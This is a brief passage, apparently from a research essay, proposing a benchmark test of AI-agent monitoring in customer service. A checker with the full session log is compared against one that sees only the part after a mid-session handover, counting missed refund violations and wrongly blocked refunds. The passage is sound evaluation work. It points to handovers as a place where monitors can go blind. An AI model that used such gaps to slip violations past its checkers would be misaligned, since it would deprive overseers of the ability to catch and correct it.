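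This would be easy to test with existing benchmarks. Researchers could stop a customer-service session halfway, hand the open case to a new agent, and give one checker the full log and another only the part after the handover. They could then use the benchmark's record of legitimate refunds to count the violations each checker missed and the proper refunds it blocked.
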